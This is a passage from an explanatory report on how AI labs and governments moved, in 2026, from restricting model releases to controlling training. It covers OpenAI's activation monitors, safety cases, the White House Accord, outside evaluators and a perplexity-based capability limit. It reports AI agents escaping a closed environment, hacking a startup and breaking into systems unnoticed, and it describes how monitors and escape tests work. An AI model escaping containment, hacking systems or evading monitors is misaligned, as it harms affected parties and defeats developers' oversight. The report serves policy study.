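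OpenAI also set new conditions for training, which are more exact than anything it has published about release. They apply to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and to any use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to larger AI models to investigate. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to stop the activity. It estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

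According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said work that did not meet the requirements would stay stopped for "as long as it takes".

Part of the disagreement came from different facts. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic had mistakenly given its models internet access. The companies' rules also differed. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, while six months earlier Anthropic had removed its promise to pause.

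Anthropic's conclusion also depended on its staff following the safeguards, which was a lot to assume of a company that had recently gone months without noticing break-ins by its own models. By the end of August it had paused some of its riskier training as well, and the two companies' practices ended up more alike than their announcements suggested.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and described pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. The labs acted voluntarily in August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last depends on market pressure and how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

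### Safety cases

A stricter approach would reverse the burden of proof by requiring developers to make a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators have long written them. With ordinary pre-release tests, a developer looks for problems and may release the model if it finds none that seem serious. *Safety Cases Explained*, a LessWrong post, adds that a company can also release a model despite bad results. With a safety case, the developer has to give positive reasons for believing the model is safe, and weak reasons count against release even if nobody has found a fault.

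Suppose a company claims that a model cannot reach the internet during training. The safety case would break the claim into parts, such as whether the model can leave its own computer, whether that computer can reach an outside network, and whether staff would notice in time. It would give evidence for each part and state what remains uncertain. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest part. OpenAI has had its strongest models try to escape in this way. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, still reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

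On 28 September, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed applying this method to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Under its guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve each run, and staff would record any objections beforehand.

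All three of those people work for OpenAI, and the head of safety may not be very independent. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that during the summer OpenAI merged oversight of its safety teams into a post that also covers research. OpenAI argued that this would let safety staff influence models earlier, but they may also find it harder to stop a run that their own superior wants. Mowshowitz would also let the board and ordinary technical staff say no. He thought OpenAI would be far safer if it did everything in its guidelines, but that this still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

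By 18 November, OpenAI had put a version of this into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. This is the closest any of the companies has come to making withholding routine, because every model must now pass a review before leaving the company, and one that fails can stay in internal deployment. But OpenAI wrote only that its advisory group "may" review these decisions and that a board committee may oversee them, and it can change the procedure at any time.

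### Amodei's call and the White House Accord

A company that binds itself still has to worry about competitors that don't, so the leaders of both companies turned to agreements in September. Dario Amodei proposed in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and work towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, giving evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised to match that commitment.

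Seventeen days later, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls work, an independent outside party would assess them, and a committee of independent board members would receive the reports.

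The accord sets no threshold above which a company must hold a model back. The signatories promised to fix problems, but they could do so after release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no single test method and appoints no common auditor, so each company could choose its own method and auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it added no legal requirements.

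The accord has had some effect. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked the agreements to its commitments under it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR would examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo would look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

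The terms limit what the public will learn. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the access is less than Altman promised in September. None of the four groups can veto a release, but they can make a bad decision embarrassing, which may be enough to deter a company that is preparing to sell shares.

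### A limit based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a proposal on 22 November that would add the threshold the accord lacks. He wants developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until they can monitor and understand their models better. He would measure that level partly by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity on that token is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If it gives the next correct token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity there is 8. Its perplexity over both tokens is the square root of their product, √(2 × 8) = 4. By the usual convention, OpenAI publishes the natural logarithm of this average, which here would be about 1.39. A lower score on either measure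 means better predictions.

OpenAI evaluated its models on parts of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table gives the scores from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* and one that Microsoft published in response. The third column is derived from the second.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the developer reported |
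|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | Roughly level with the base of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Recent OpenAI models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large advances in hacking and mathematics |
| Models OpenAI expects | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities, not yet known |

Such a measure is attractive because developers can calculate it for a base model, before they spend months turning that model into a product. It also reflects both better training methods and larger computers. Governments have tended to set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training, so a company that trains more efficiently can build a stronger model without crossing them. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, preferred perplexity for this reason.

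Mint reported several weaknesses that Pachocki himself listed. The most serious one for a limit is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Teaching a model to reason before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop at the agreed score and keep improving its models for years, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, and as models approach it, ever smaller changes in the score will represent larger gains in ability.

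Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. One company's software may treat a long word as a single token while another's splits it into three, which changes the average uncertainty per token. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity, which would be an easy way to cheat. Microsoft could produce a comparable number only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's private test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead, since the number of bytes does not depend on how a company divides words.

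Choosing the number is also difficult. Pachocki accepts that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so developers would have to fix a limit without knowing which abilities lie just beyond it. They could set it too low and give up useful models for no benefit, or set it too high and act too late.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to Pachocki's proposal when he made it. Anthropic may have had a legal reason for not publishing its scores as Microsoft did. Mowshowitz noted that after its share sale, Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law discourages new disclosures. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also face antitrust problems. A law requiring them to hold back those products would remove that obstacle.

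### What the law can stop

The EU has the strongest legal power over release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which companies cannot rewrite themselves. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A company that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

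However, the Commission will normally use this power only after a model has reached the market, because the Act does not require developers to get a licence before launch. A company could also comply by withdrawing the model from Europe and selling it everywhere else. Developers did not mention this power among their reasons for restricting models in 2026.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice make a broader promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This does restrict release, but each company sets its own criteria and decides whether its models meet them.

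American states have mainly required disclosure. Under California's SB 53, developers must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they decide whether to deploy, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the embarrassment of a public violation probably matters more. A company may revise its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January.

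Companies have been careful about which promises they make subject to these laws. In May, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California and EU rules. It is separate from the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. TensorFeed, a site about the AI industry, noted that Anthropic had made the same division in December 2025. The split lets a company promise more in its voluntary policy than it would risk in a legal document, but it also makes those extra promises easier to withdraw.

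State officials have tried to go further through the courts. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approved OpenAI's guardrails. California sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents of lost control. A ruling for Florida would restrict OpenAI more than any of its own policies do, but it would not apply to other developers. OpenAI responded that states should make policies for the whole industry.

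Both leading companies say they want national rules. OpenAI called for mandatory safety requirements in September, and Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's federal plan from June, found that the plan explained how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or qualify assessors. Without those three things, a law could not specify when a company should withhold a model.

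### From releasing models to training them

In April, people were arguing about who should be allowed to use a finished model. By November, OpenAI's new requirements, the outside assessments and Pachocki's limits all dealt mainly with what happens before a model is finished. The Hugging Face attack explains much of this shift, because it involved unreleased models, which no release rule could have stopped. Release rules also wouldn't stop AI research that runs without people, because a company could do it without releasing anything. In a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

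If developers did stop training at a shared limit on abilities, they would have no models beyond it to withhold. A model that nobody trains cannot leak or escape, and it gives no developer a private lead. Critics who worry about companies keeping the best models for themselves should therefore prefer such a limit to withholding.

So far, the training rules have applied in addition to decisions about release. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn, cancelled one model during the pause, and tightened the cyber limits on the next. Its three-stage review also separates training from release, since a model can be safe enough to train and use internally but not to sell.

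Pachocki's argument for continuing to train models suggests why access tiers, at least, would last. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the strongest reason to build smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI, by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. OpenAI would make this a main purpose of deployment. Models built for that job need the hacking skills that companies now block for the public, so developers would have reason to give vetted defenders access first.

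A limit on future training also does not settle what OpenAI and Anthropic should do with the unreleased models they already have. Under Pachocki's proposal, both companies could keep using those models unless developers set the limit below the level the two companies have already reached.
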